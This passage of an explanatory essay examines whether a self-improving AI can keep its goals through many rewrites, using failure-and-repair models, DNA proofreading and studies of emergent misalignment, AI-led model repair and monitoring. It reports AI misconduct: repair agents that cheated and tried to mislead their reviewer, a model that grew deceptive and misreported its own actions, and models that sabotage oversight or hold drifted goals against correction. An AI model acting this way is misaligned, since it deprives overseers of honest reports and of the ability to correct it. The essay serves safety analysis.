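The calculation assumes that faults the first check misses are no harder for the second check to catch than other faults. Suppose one in 10,000 damaging rewrites produces a fault that neither check can detect, perhaps because both rely on the same mistaken description of the goals. The loss rate then cannot fall below one in 10 billion, and the total risk is about 10 percent, a hundred times what it would be if the checks were independent. Adding more checks with the same blind spot would not reduce this risk. For a total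 risk of 1 percent, only about one in 100,000 damaging rewrites could escape every check.

Repair also has to be quick. If damaged goals have a 1 percent chance of becoming unfixable at each rewrite, even an overseer who corrects all the rest at the next rewrite fails to repair one fault in a hundred. Over a billion rewrites, the chance of survival is then 0.005 percent.

Repair therefore shrinks the exponent but removes it only if l is zero, so that no fault can ever become permanent. In that case, the AI would have damaged goals for a small fraction of the time, d/(d + r), however long it kept rewriting itself. If each rewrite has an even chance of repairing an existing fault, that fraction is about two versions in a million. The participant said that a system which muddles through has no leftover probability of failure that accumulates, but this is true only if l is zero. For any fixed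 l above zero, the goals will eventually be lost, though perhaps only after far more than a billion rewrites. The objection does refute the step from "each rewrite sometimes goes wrong" to "the goals will almost surely be lost", because that step leaves out r, the chance of repair.

### Repair without proof in cells and in a puzzle

Cells copy DNA very accurately because they check it in stages. The usual textbook figures are rough. The enzyme that builds the new strand matches each base to its partner on the old strand, and picks a wrong one about once in 100,000 bases. A mismatched base stalls the enzyme, which usually removes the base and tries again. This proofreading eliminates about 99 percent of the errors. Other proteins then scan the new strand for remaining mismatches and correct most of them. The final error rate is between one in a billion and one in 10 billion per base. A human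 cell copies about 6 billion base pairs when it divides, so selection alone would leave about 60,000 mistakes, while the three stages together leave about six at most.

The last stage requires the cell to distinguish the old strand from the new one. A mismatch shows that one of two bases is wrong but not which one, and choosing at random would make half of the errors permanent. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the old strand carries chemical marks that the new strand lacks for a short time after copying, and the repair proteins cut the error out of the unmarked strand. If the cell copies the DNA again before the repair, the wrong base gains a matching partner, and mismatch repair can no longer detect the error. This corresponds to the transition from damaged to lost in the three-state model.

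*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result with language models. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that write out the whole solution usually go wrong within a few hundred steps. MAKER instead made a separate call to a small, cheap model for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

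For every move, the system collected answers until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is a single rival answer, the right one wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the model errs once in a thousand times, about the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers. With one answer per move, the chance of finishing without an error would be exp(−1,049), which is effectively zero. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the wrong move wins about once in a billion times, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a lead of four would give the same chance over a billion moves. In the actual run, MAKER made every move correctly.

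Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the model gave the right answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time, more voting would make the mistake more likely. Requiring a lead of three votes would select the right answer in 23 percent of cases, and requiring a lead of ten would select it in less than 2 percent. The run came closest to this on one move that took 18 rounds of voting, although nothing about the move looked unusual. The model also gave two wrong answers to the same move more often than it would have if its errors were independent. The researchers made these double errors less common by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, both of which tended to accompany confused reasoning.

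An AI that repairs its own goals may lack what made these two successes possible. The cell has the old strand as a template. The puzzle's rules determine the right move, so the researchers could measure the model's error rate in advance and use it to choose the lead. Nothing that happened during the million steps could change the model, the strategy or the voting rule.

An AI could keep an exact copy of the text or code that states its goals, since ordinary error-correcting codes can preserve a file almost indefinitely. But if a rewrite changes how the AI interprets that file, its goals have changed even though the file hasn't. The AI could also compare the new version's decisions with the old one's, but most rewrites are meant to improve decisions, so the two versions ought to differ. Someone then has to judge whether each difference is an improvement or a fault, without a template that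 could settle the question.

### When the fault is in the checker

Another participant in 2013 replied that the objection works for machines that people modify, but the argument was about machines that modify themselves. If the bug is in the code that decides on modifications, there is no reason to expect the AI to find it. The bug might make the AI mislabel bugs, and the AI might then introduce more of them.

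The repair model can accommodate this reply. Suppose that one damaging rewrite in a thousand disables the checker, so that it approves every fault, including its own. With d at one in a million, this happens about once in a billion rewrites. Damage then goes uncaught, and the AI loses its goals after roughly another million rewrites. The chance of disabling the checker therefore sets a lower limit on the risk, just as a shared blind spot does. Cells have the same weakness. When mutations disable mismatch repair, a cell accumulates further mutations about 100 to 1,000 times faster, and people who inherit a defect in one of the repair genes have a much higher risk of colon cancer.

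Engineers usually respond by having two checkers that inspect each other. If each one breaks once in a billion rewrites, and the other notices and restores it within 1,000 rewrites, the AI loses both only if the second breaks during that interval. The chance of this over a billion rewrites is about two in a million. Self-repair can therefore still work, provided that no single rewrite can alter both checkers and that they don't share a weakness. An AI that can freely change all of its own code meets the first condition only if it chooses to limit its rewrites in this way.

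Another reply in the same discussion is harder to answer with redundancy. The respondent asked what would return a drifting system to its original goal, H, rather than some other goal, G. An AI might well correct errors in its own competence, because almost any goal gives it a reason to plan and predict better, and many different designs would make it an effective agent. No comparable pressure favours H over G. The AI may learn what its makers intended without being moved to act on it. A disposition to return to H would solve the problem if it survived every modification, but the designers would then have to preserve that disposition, which is the kind of problem they started with.

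The participant who had raised the repair objection answered that an intelligent agent's efforts are not random stumbling, and that large, untidy organisations such as Google and hedge funds are already moving toward machine intelligence while still trying to keep their values. This is true, but intelligence improves an agent's ability to find faults by its own standards. An AI that has come to pursue G will regard what remains of H as the fault. The model's r therefore covers two repair rates. The rate for faults in competence should be high and rise as the AI improves. The rate for faults in the goals may be low, and it may fall to zero once the damage reaches whatever the AI uses to tell good goals from bad ones.

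### How common are faults that hide?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, thought this kind of damage unlikely. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on Arbital, he argues that the most worrying design errors are those that stay hidden, presumably because the resulting AI has a motive to conceal them. Such a bug has to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimises. Christiano grants that avoiding all bugs is hard, but thinks avoiding this very specific kind is probably much easier.

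He also thinks that ordinary empirical methods can provide fairly high confidence. Bugs tend to appear in situations nobody anticipated, but such a situation is unlikely to disable several different supervisory systems at once. Earlier versions can watch their successors work and check that each change functions as intended. Designers can also make deception hard to hide, since even an AI that deceives selectively presumably has to calculate when to do so, and others could monitor that calculation. And if a change brings only a small gain in productivity, the old version is still nearly as capable as the new one and can examine the new version's arguments and finished work.

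Much of this is an argument that the shared blind spot is small, and the model can be used to calculate how small it has to be. If one rewrite in a million does damage and a billion rewrites are still to come, keeping the total risk near 1 percent requires that at most about one damaging rewrite in 100,000 escape every supervisor. Christiano gives good reasons to think such faults are rare, but "rare" could easily mean one in a thousand, and he gives no estimate. He also rejects the figure of a billion rewrites, and the requirement is much easier to meet if there are far fewer.

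If each version checks only the next, it may accept a successor whose goals differ from its own by less than it can detect. A thousand such differences in the same direction may add up to a large change that no version had reason to reject. Keeping the original version to check every later one would prevent this, much as a cell checks new DNA against the old strand, but the original may be far too weak to understand what the thousandth version is doing. A more recent version would be closer in ability to the one it checks, but its own goals may already have drifted.

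Christiano also answers the worry that many safe designs lie very close to unsafe ones, so that a small slip could turn one into the other. He replies that people choose which AI to build, and can prefer designs separated from deceptive ones by a wide gap, in which every intermediate design either fails to work or is obviously malignant. Overseers would then notice the result of a slip. Such a design would reduce l directly, but the essay does not describe one.

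### Undoing a bad change

In a 2018 online discussion, one participant responded to a researcher's argument that an AI could not safely improve itself over and over without something close to proof. The participant said this fear assumes an AI built around an explicit utility function, which a faulty change might alter in a random direction. The participant expected a bad change to make a powerful AI somewhat worse at its work rather than make it pursue human extinction, and to leave it competent enough to notice the decline and undo the change. The participant's example was OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 well despite a bug that penalised it for reaching level 25.

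A second participant was less reassured by systems that work despite serious bugs, because sometimes they work because two bugs cancel out. For example, a learning program might adjust itself to lower its score when it should raise it, while the score also has the wrong sign, so that a high score means a bad result. The program learns correctly. If someone fixes only one of the bugs, it starts learning to do the opposite of what its makers want. The first participant replied that anyone who fixed only one would notice the problem immediately, and would then either restore the old version or find the other bug.

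This reply is convincing for an error that reverses everything the program does. But the first participant also described a more typical bug, a missing minus sign in a usually small term, which makes learning slightly less efficient. A similarly small error in how an AI evaluates rare situations would barely affect its everyday performance. Undoing a change requires a visible decline in performance, which is a more reliable sign of damaged competence than of damaged goals.

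The second participant also mentioned Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s to revise its own rules. Its changes sometimes crippled it, and Lenat had to notice that it had stopped working and restart it. The first participant thought that an AI with general reasoning ability would be much more careful and would test a modification on a copy of itself before adopting it. The second doubted that an AI would understand the need for this as soon as it could modify itself. For example, it might make a change that it believed would affect only its actions, and expect to regret any mistake later, without seeing that the change would also stop it from regretting the mistake.

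Their disagreement turned partly on the difference between one decision and a policy. Each change may look worth making on its own, even if an AI that makes every such change will eventually meet with disaster. The first participant suggested that an AI worried about a one-in-a-million chance of critical error could spend part of its first 10,000 years reducing it. The researcher who had started the discussion expected the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to take place within hours, which would leave no such interval. The researcher also feared that a small bug might open a security flaw that goes unnoticed for a long time until some process within the AI exploits it, perhaps suddenly. In the model, such a fault looks harmless while it is still repairable, then moves to the lost state in a single step.

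### Basins of attraction

Christiano later proposed an explanation of what draws a system back to H. He argued that corrigible systems, those that help their overseers correct them, lie in a broad basin of attraction, a set of goal states from which small deviations tend to shrink. An AI that mostly wants its overseers to stay in control would tell them where it falls short of that, and would prefer successors at least as corrigible as itself. It would not need a perfect copy of its makers' goals, as long as it remained willing to let them correct it.

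In a simple model, even a basin that pulls weakly is enough to prevent slow drift in an AI's goals. Suppose that each rewrite adds a random error of typical size s to the goals, and nothing pulls them back. The errors accumulate as a random walk, and after a billion rewrites the goals are typically about 32,000s away from where they began. Now suppose that each rewrite also removes 1 percent of the existing deviation. The typical deviation is then about 7s after a thousand rewrites and still about 7s after a trillion.

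However, a basin has an edge, and deviations grow beyond it. If the errors follow a bell curve and the edge is seven times as far out as the typical deviation, the chance of crossing it during a billion rewrites is at most about 0.3 percent. If the edge is only five times as far out, the AI will almost certainly cross it. The bell curve is a favourable assumption because it makes very large errors extremely rare. One bad rewrite could carry the AI over the edge, and the compounding-failure argument is about rare, large errors more than gradual drift.

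The calculation also assumes that correction pulls the system towards corrigibility. An AI corrects only the deviations that it or its overseers can detect and that it counts as deviations. Suppose an AI has a slightly wrong idea of what it means to manipulate its overseers. It will report and fix whatever it counts as manipulation, and it will build successors that share the same wrong idea. Repeated correction then holds the system at a stable point slightly away from corrigibility. Its overseers can move it only if they discover the difference, which is harder if the AI manipulates them in ways it does not recognise as manipulation. This is the same problem as in the case of G and H, with corrigibility in place of H.

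The researcher who began the 2018 discussion would have been happy to let a corrigible AI improve itself without formal guarantees if corrigibility had a simple core that machine learning could capture, if AIs became more corrigible as they became more powerful, and if it were easy to stop rogue processes from taking over inside them. The researcher thought it unlikely that all three were true. No experiment has yet followed an AI's corrigibility through a long series of rewrites that it made to itself. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how damage to a language model's behaviour spreads, and how easily people or other models can reverse it.

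### Damage and repair in language models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. To study it, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on one subject, such as health or car maintenance, and then asked it 44 unrelated questions (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. A fault introduced in one area can therefore cause harmful behavior in others, which is evidence against the expectation that a faulty change will merely make an AI less competent.

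Training the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code, 2 percent of the number that had caused the damage, reduced its rate of malicious answers to 0.1 percent. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5 percent. On a wider range of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level by the end of training. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour without reversing its source. An overseer who tested only for malicious answers would have considered both repairs almost complete.

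The OpenAI researchers also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally active when the model processes speech by morally dubious characters. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, whereas the behavioural tests detected no misalignment until bad examples made up 25 percent of the data for health advice and 75 percent for code. This supports Christiano's suggestion that overseers can monitor the calculations behind an AI's behaviour, and it gives them a second check that misses different problems than the behavioural tests do.

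Another of their results counts against his view that self-concealing faults are a narrow class. When they trained a model on coding tasks in a way that led it to cheat, it scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment, yet it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, although nobody had trained it to hide anything. If ordinary faults tend to make a model conceal them, damage to the goals and damage to the checking are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities underestimates the risk. The toxic-persona feature was also more active in this model, so a check on the internals could have caught what the main test missed. The researchers caution that their case was easy, since they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and could reproduce it at will.

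The internal features can also be used to repair a model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted individual features in four models whose internals are open to researchers. Turning features down returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misbehaviour, and turning the same features up made sound models give misaligned answers as much as 62 percent of the time. An AI able to adjust such features in itself could quickly repair a great deal of damage, but it could cause as much just as quickly if it adjusted a feature in the wrong direction.

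A repair can backfire even when it is aimed at the right feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers pushed a model's activity away from the misaligned persona while training it on harmful medical data. Broad misalignment rose from about 24 percent to about 51 percent, whereas a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it. Training may have compensated for the push by strengthening the persona. When the researchers blocked the persona direction entirely under the same training method, misalignment fell. The increase comes from one model size, one kind of data and a single training run per condition, so it may not be typical. It still illustrates what the second participant feared in 2018, that an apparently sensible correction could make matters worse because something else in the system offsets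 it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AIs can make the repairs. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for the failure, but never the test questions, and the researchers kept a separate benchmark hidden from them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

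For all ten failures, the method with the best score also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using only one benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over, which further supports using several different checks. But the repairs were partial. In two comparisons on flattery, the full team of agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score. These figures are not repair rates, but they are far below 99.9 percent.

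In a smaller experiment, closer to the case of one version repairing the next, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what the released model went through. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. This is direct evidence for Christiano's claim that an older system can usefully correct a newer one, at least when the two are nearly equal in ability.

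Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten failures together, because repairing one can aggravate another. The researchers cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a request the same way with or without irrelevant cues. The technique can reduce flattery, but it can also entrench a model's existing misaligned tendencies. Corrective pressure of this kind makes behaviour more stable whether the behaviour is good or bad, and critics of the basin claim have to worry about that possibility.

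Monitoring found cheating in 39 (2.4 percent) of the 1,601 methods proposed by the agents doing the repairs. In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer who approved their plans. None of the 39 became the reported method for any failure. Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the code reviewer and the final judge of suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three roles, and the monitoring may have missed other cases. The study covers only failures that already have benchmarks, and nobody can train against a failure that has no test. It also did not examine whether the repairs survive extensive further training, as they would have to in a system that keeps changing.

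Developers also repair errors more crudely, by rejecting a bad version. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI found this decline before release by comparing the model with its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, so it would have scored higher than its predecessor on a test of usefulness alone.

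The case shows that developers can detect a regression in honesty and act on it, at a commercial cost. It doesn't show how many faults such tests miss, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI intends to look for the root cause and to train the desired behaviour by rewarding it. However, Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that later versions of GPT-6 will use the same base model. If the cause lies in that model, the new training could suppress the deception without removing its source, much as training on correct health advice did for the model that wrote insecure code.

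## How many rewrites there would be

Christiano thought the figure of a billion rewrites was misleading. He wrote on Arbital that in the most extreme case we should perhaps talk about "tens" of changes. If he is right, the acceptable failure chance for each rewrite is at least 10 million times higher than in the compounding-failure argument, and ordinary testing might be enough to show that a rewrite stays below it. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a rewrite and on what happens after the first few dozen.

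### Ten steps of 30 percent

Christiano starts counting rewrites when AI does most of the work of designing AI. He thinks bugs before that point are not catastrophic. After it, the AI needs few changes to become far better at design. A 30 percent gain in efficiency is fairly small for a significant software change, but ten such gains multiply efficiency by nearly 14 (1.3^10). He argues that by then the AI's design ability has made its makers' earlier work obsolete, so they only have to worry about roughly the first ten changes.

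For an AI to have a 99 percent chance of getting through ten rewrites without a failure, each rewrite can have a failure chance of about 0.1 percent. Testers could support that rate with about 3,000 trials per rewrite without a failure, compared with 300 billion per rewrite if there were a billion rewrites. The trials would still have to resemble the situations the AI later meets.

The number of steps stays low even for much larger gains. If each step improves the AI by a fraction g, a total gain of G takes ln(G)/ln(1 + g) steps. The table applies this formula to a millionfold gain.

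| Gain at each step | Steps to a millionfold gain | Failure chance per step for 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | one in 2,000 |
| 30% | 53 | one in 5,300 |
| 1% | about 1,390 | one in 140,000 |
| one part in a million | 13.8 million | one in 1.4 billion |

A trillionfold gain would take only 106 rewrites if each improved the AI by 30 percent. If a billion rewrites produced a millionfold gain, each would improve the AI by about one part in 72 million.

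An AI could still make a billion rewrites if most of them were tiny or did not improve it at all. For example, it might move to new hardware, replace worn-out parts or adapt to unfamiliar conditions long after it had stopped getting smarter. Fallenstein was thinking of an AI working across the solar system, which would often have reason to make such changes. Christiano's arithmetic limits only the number of large improvements, but a small change made for another reason can also damage the AI's goals.

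### What batching does to the risk

Developers usually improve software through many small edits, so each of ten 30 percent changes would have to combine many edits. Christiano claims that waiting to assemble a 30 percent gain before deploying it slows progress by less than 25 percent, and probably by much less. Just before deployment, the developer is using a version only 1/1.3, or 77 percent, as productive as the one that is ready, a loss of 23 percent. The average loss is smaller. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the productivity of the version in use, a developer who deploys every edit at once gains 30 percent in ln(1.3) ≈ 0.262 units of time, while one who waits needs 0.3. Waiting slows progress by about 13 percent. Waiting for a doubling would slow it by 31 percent, and waiting for the nearly 14-fold gain from all ten changes would slow it by about 80 percent.

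Putting edits in a package does not make them safer. If each edit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, a package of a million edits has a 63 percent chance of corrupting them. The goals have a 0.005 percent chance of surviving ten such packages, the same as if the AI had adopted the 10 million edits one at a time.

Batching edits helps if someone checks each package as a whole. A developer can examine ten packages far more thoroughly than 10 million edits, and can find faults that arise only when several edits work together. If a package has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that corrupts the goals, a check that catches nine such faults in ten reduces the risk to 0.1 percent.

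A package of edits is less likely to fail if the edits share a possible flaw than if their risks are independent, and the same is true of a long series of rewrites. If 1,000 edits all rely on one assumption that has a 0.1 percent chance of being false, the package has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, compared with 63 percent if each edit carried its own independent 0.1 percent risk.

Christiano answers the worry about summed risks with the example of ordinary software. A typical software change contains many small features and often fails, but not with overwhelming probability. He adds that the failures of related changes are highly correlated. This is a good answer to anyone who infers near-certain failure from the number of edits alone. It is much weaker evidence that a package of edits can reach a failure chance of 0.1 percent, because software that "often fails" is far less reliable than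 that. Developers tolerate those failures because they can patch the program afterwards. To get from ordinary software to 0.1 percent, Christiano also needs his separate claim that faults that conceal themselves are rare.

### Handing the problem to later versions

The chain of rewrites continues past ten steps. If an AI kept accepting a 0.1 percent risk at every step, the probability that its goals survived would be 37 percent after 1,000 steps and 0.005 percent after 10,000. Christiano claims that people can delegate this problem to the AI. He argues that an AI with human-level reasoning is also human-level at judging how reliable a system is and at building reliable ones, so the remaining question is how much it helps to do the work in advance. He suspects that it doesn't help much.

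Delegation therefore works over the long run only if later versions keep reducing the risk, as in Sinick's series of falling failure chances. Their greater skill at engineering is a plausible reason to expect this.

Christiano supports delegation with a simple model in which an AI shares its makers' values and can estimate any quantity as well as people can. The value of building a particular successor is one such quantity, so the AI will not predictably overrate or underrate it. It will make sensible trade-offs between reliability and efficiency, and will refuse changes that are too risky. But the model assumes that the AI already has the right values when people delegate to it, and doesn't show that the AI could ever become confident enough to approve the changes it wants. Christiano accepts that an AI might rightly refuse risky changes and lose too much efficiency by doing so, but he considers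 this another engineering problem that people can delegate.

In her 2013 exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein said that the first designers could study the first AI in detail but not the millionth, because version 999,999 would have designed it on principles they didn't understand. They could trust the millionth only because of how it came about. Each AI in the chain, starting with the first, would have to build only safe AIs that themselves built only safe AIs. The first AI would not be clever enough to understand the millionth either, so it would have to be able to reason in the same way. Fallenstein thought existing program verification was a poor model for this reasoning because it deals with exact behaviour, for example by showing that a loop must end because a counter falls on every pass.

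Delegation also relies on a chain of trust, because people who leave the eleventh version to the tenth are trusting it to choose well without knowing what it will choose. Fallenstein wanted the first designers to have a general reason to trust the entire chain. Christiano would settle for good judgement at each step, exercised by whichever system is most capable at the time. The first designers would then need to be confident of about ten versions instead of a million. However, they would have to be confident that the tenth still shares their goals as well as being better at engineering, because its mistakes about those goals will affect everything that follows.

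Christiano considers one way an early mistake might become permanent. If the makers leave out a valid pattern of reasoning, the first AI may treat that pattern as an error and design successors that also reject it. He doubts this would last, because an AI that tries to predict accurately will accept whatever patterns of reasoning help it do so. His argument is persuasive for mistakes that cause wrong predictions. But an AI with slightly wrong goals can still predict the world perfectly, so trying to predict accurately would not correct its goals.

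Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company delegated a safety research problem to agents running on its language model Claude. The agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The experiment shows that agents can do delegated safety research when they have a clear score to improve, but nobody has a comparable score for whether goals will last through a long series of rewrites.

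### What counts as a rewrite

Participants in the 2013 discussions counted different things as self-modification. Yudkowsky used the term for cases where a system deliberately edits its own low-level algorithms, which excluded a person changing their diet in order to think differently. He offered the made-up word "fzoom" to anyone who disliked this usage.

Another participant then asked about less clear cases. When a forecaster adjusts a weather-prediction program, the forecaster and computer together could count as a single system that has modified itself. People also adopt new mental habits, such as avoiding certain decisions when they feel a certain emotion, and can convince themselves that the habit is an improvement. The participant asked why the obstacles to self-trust that MIRI was studying should affect future AIs but not these cases, and would not have accepted the answer that these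 cases fell outside Yudkowsky's definition.

Steinhardt thought MIRI had separated self-modification too sharply from everything else. He pointed out that almost any form of learning is self-modification, so AI algorithms were already modifying themselves all the time. The same disagreement came up in 2018 over gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters to reduce its errors. One participant saw these adjustments as modifications that nothing checks. Another did not consider them self-modification, because the AI does not choose them, but thought they might qualify if the AI had learned when to run gradient descent on itself and which data to use.

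These definitions give very different counts. If each new version of an AI is one rewrite, N could be ten, and a 99 percent chance that every rewrite succeeds allows each one a failure chance of one in 1,000. If each gradient descent update is one rewrite, ten versions trained with a million updates each make N equal to 10 million, and the allowed chance falls to one in a billion. For an AI that learns continuously for years, N could be much higher.

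But how we define a rewrite does not change the danger. If a new version has a 0.1 percent chance of having lost its goals, it has that chance whether we count its training as one rewrite or as a million rewrites with a failure chance of about one in a billion each. The calculation goes wrong only when someone takes the number of rewrites, N, from one definition and the failure chance per rewrite, e, from another, for example by giving every gradient update the failure chance that would be plausible for a deliberate redesign of the goals.

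Yudkowsky's narrow definition suits his argument best, because the argument is about changes that the AI itself approves. In ordinary training, people choose the data and the measure of error, and the AI doesn't approve the changes. Under the narrow definition, N also depends partly on how the AI is designed. An AI that constantly edits its own code might make billions of rewrites, while one that may only propose complete new versions might make a few dozen.

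The count would fall further if, as Fallenstein suggested, only changes to the goals or to the code that checks rewrites needed extreme confidence. This is harder to apply to neural networks, because no one can identify the part that contains the goals. Emergent misalignment is a reason to count even changes that seem unrelated to goals.

### Reasons an AI might rarely rewrite itself

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that rapid progress in AI doesn't require any AI to rewrite itself. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better architectures and designing chips. None of these tasks requires universal competence, and separate AI services could automate each one. This process could produce an agent that transforms itself, which would be potentially dangerous, but it wouldn't depend on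 one.

He also expects the central approach to work better. A developer can collect data from many running copies of a system, use it to build an upgrade, and then test and deploy that upgrade. Each released version can be fixed software that doesn't learn while it runs. This resembles Christiano's batching, with the checks outside the system that changes.

Drexler's proposal doesn't necessarily make the number of rewrites small. He thinks AI services could improve AI technology at a pace with no obvious limit, and each successor they build adds to the number if successors count as rewrites. His proposal does remove the need for the AI to be the only judge of its own changes. This benefit depends on the development services staying reliable, since a fault in a service that helps build every new version could affect all of them. Drexler also acknowledges that the same services would make it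 easier for someone to build the self-transforming agents he considers unnecessary.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a different reason to expect few rewrites. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor. In one of his examples, training rewards an AI for making paper clips, but the AI comes to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. If it trained a successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting, which would make it a powerful rival. The first AI can't simply copy its own goal into the successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that it can't interpret.

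Salib argues that whether an AI recognises this danger in time depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. He considers all six possible orders and thinks this one is the most likely, because he judges recognising the risk the easiest and alignment the hardest. Most people can understand the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time around human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

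Salib's AI makes few rewrites because it thinks each one is likely to make it lose its goals, which supports part of the compounding-failure argument. If the AI is misaligned with its makers, the pause may give the makers time to solve alignment first.

Critics online replied that an AI could safely make itself faster or run on more processors. Salib treats faster hardware as a limited and relatively low-risk improvement, but suggests that an AI running much faster might still develop new priorities. Another critic suggested that the first AIs to improve themselves repeatedly may be ones that don't care about keeping their values. This is a serious problem for Salib's prediction, because a single such AI could pull ahead of all the others. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, takes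 the opposite view to Salib's. It argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence.

Competition also discourages caution. When a developer who deploys every improvement immediately has become 1,000 times more productive, one who waits to deploy improvements in packages of 30 percent will be only about 420 times more productive, and the gap keeps growing. Christiano describes the worry that careful developers will fall behind competitors who let their systems' values change. Salib recognises the same danger, but thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, perhaps by showing one another their code. He also notes that humans might keep improving AI even if every AI capable of improving itself agreed to stop. Anthropic would like developers to be able to slow down together, but warns that a slowdown could leave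 everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

### AI-built AI in 2026

Anthropic's record so far fits Christiano's count if each new model counts as a rewrite. Fourteen Claude models appear in the text and charts of its June 2026 essay, from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview. They fall into nine generations, counting each version number as one and Mythos as another. A complete list would be somewhat longer, but still in the tens.

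Smaller changes are far more numerous. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* cites an October report on work at the company, which found that code commits per engineer had risen to about five times the level six months earlier. Much of this code has nothing to do with a model's goals, so the totals don't measure N directly.

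Anthropic's monitoring figures do reach Yudkowsky's billion. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August, and that its online monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 21,000 blocked actions in a month. If each had been an irrecoverable loss of goals, no model would have lasted a day, but most were steps in everyday research and engineering. It is therefore misleading to combine a count of small actions with the failure chance of a major redesign. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

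People still direct most of the work. Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI identifies a problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it with no human involved. In August 2026, Claude did 26 percent of the work at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4 the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI does at least large portions under close direction, and none was at AL5.

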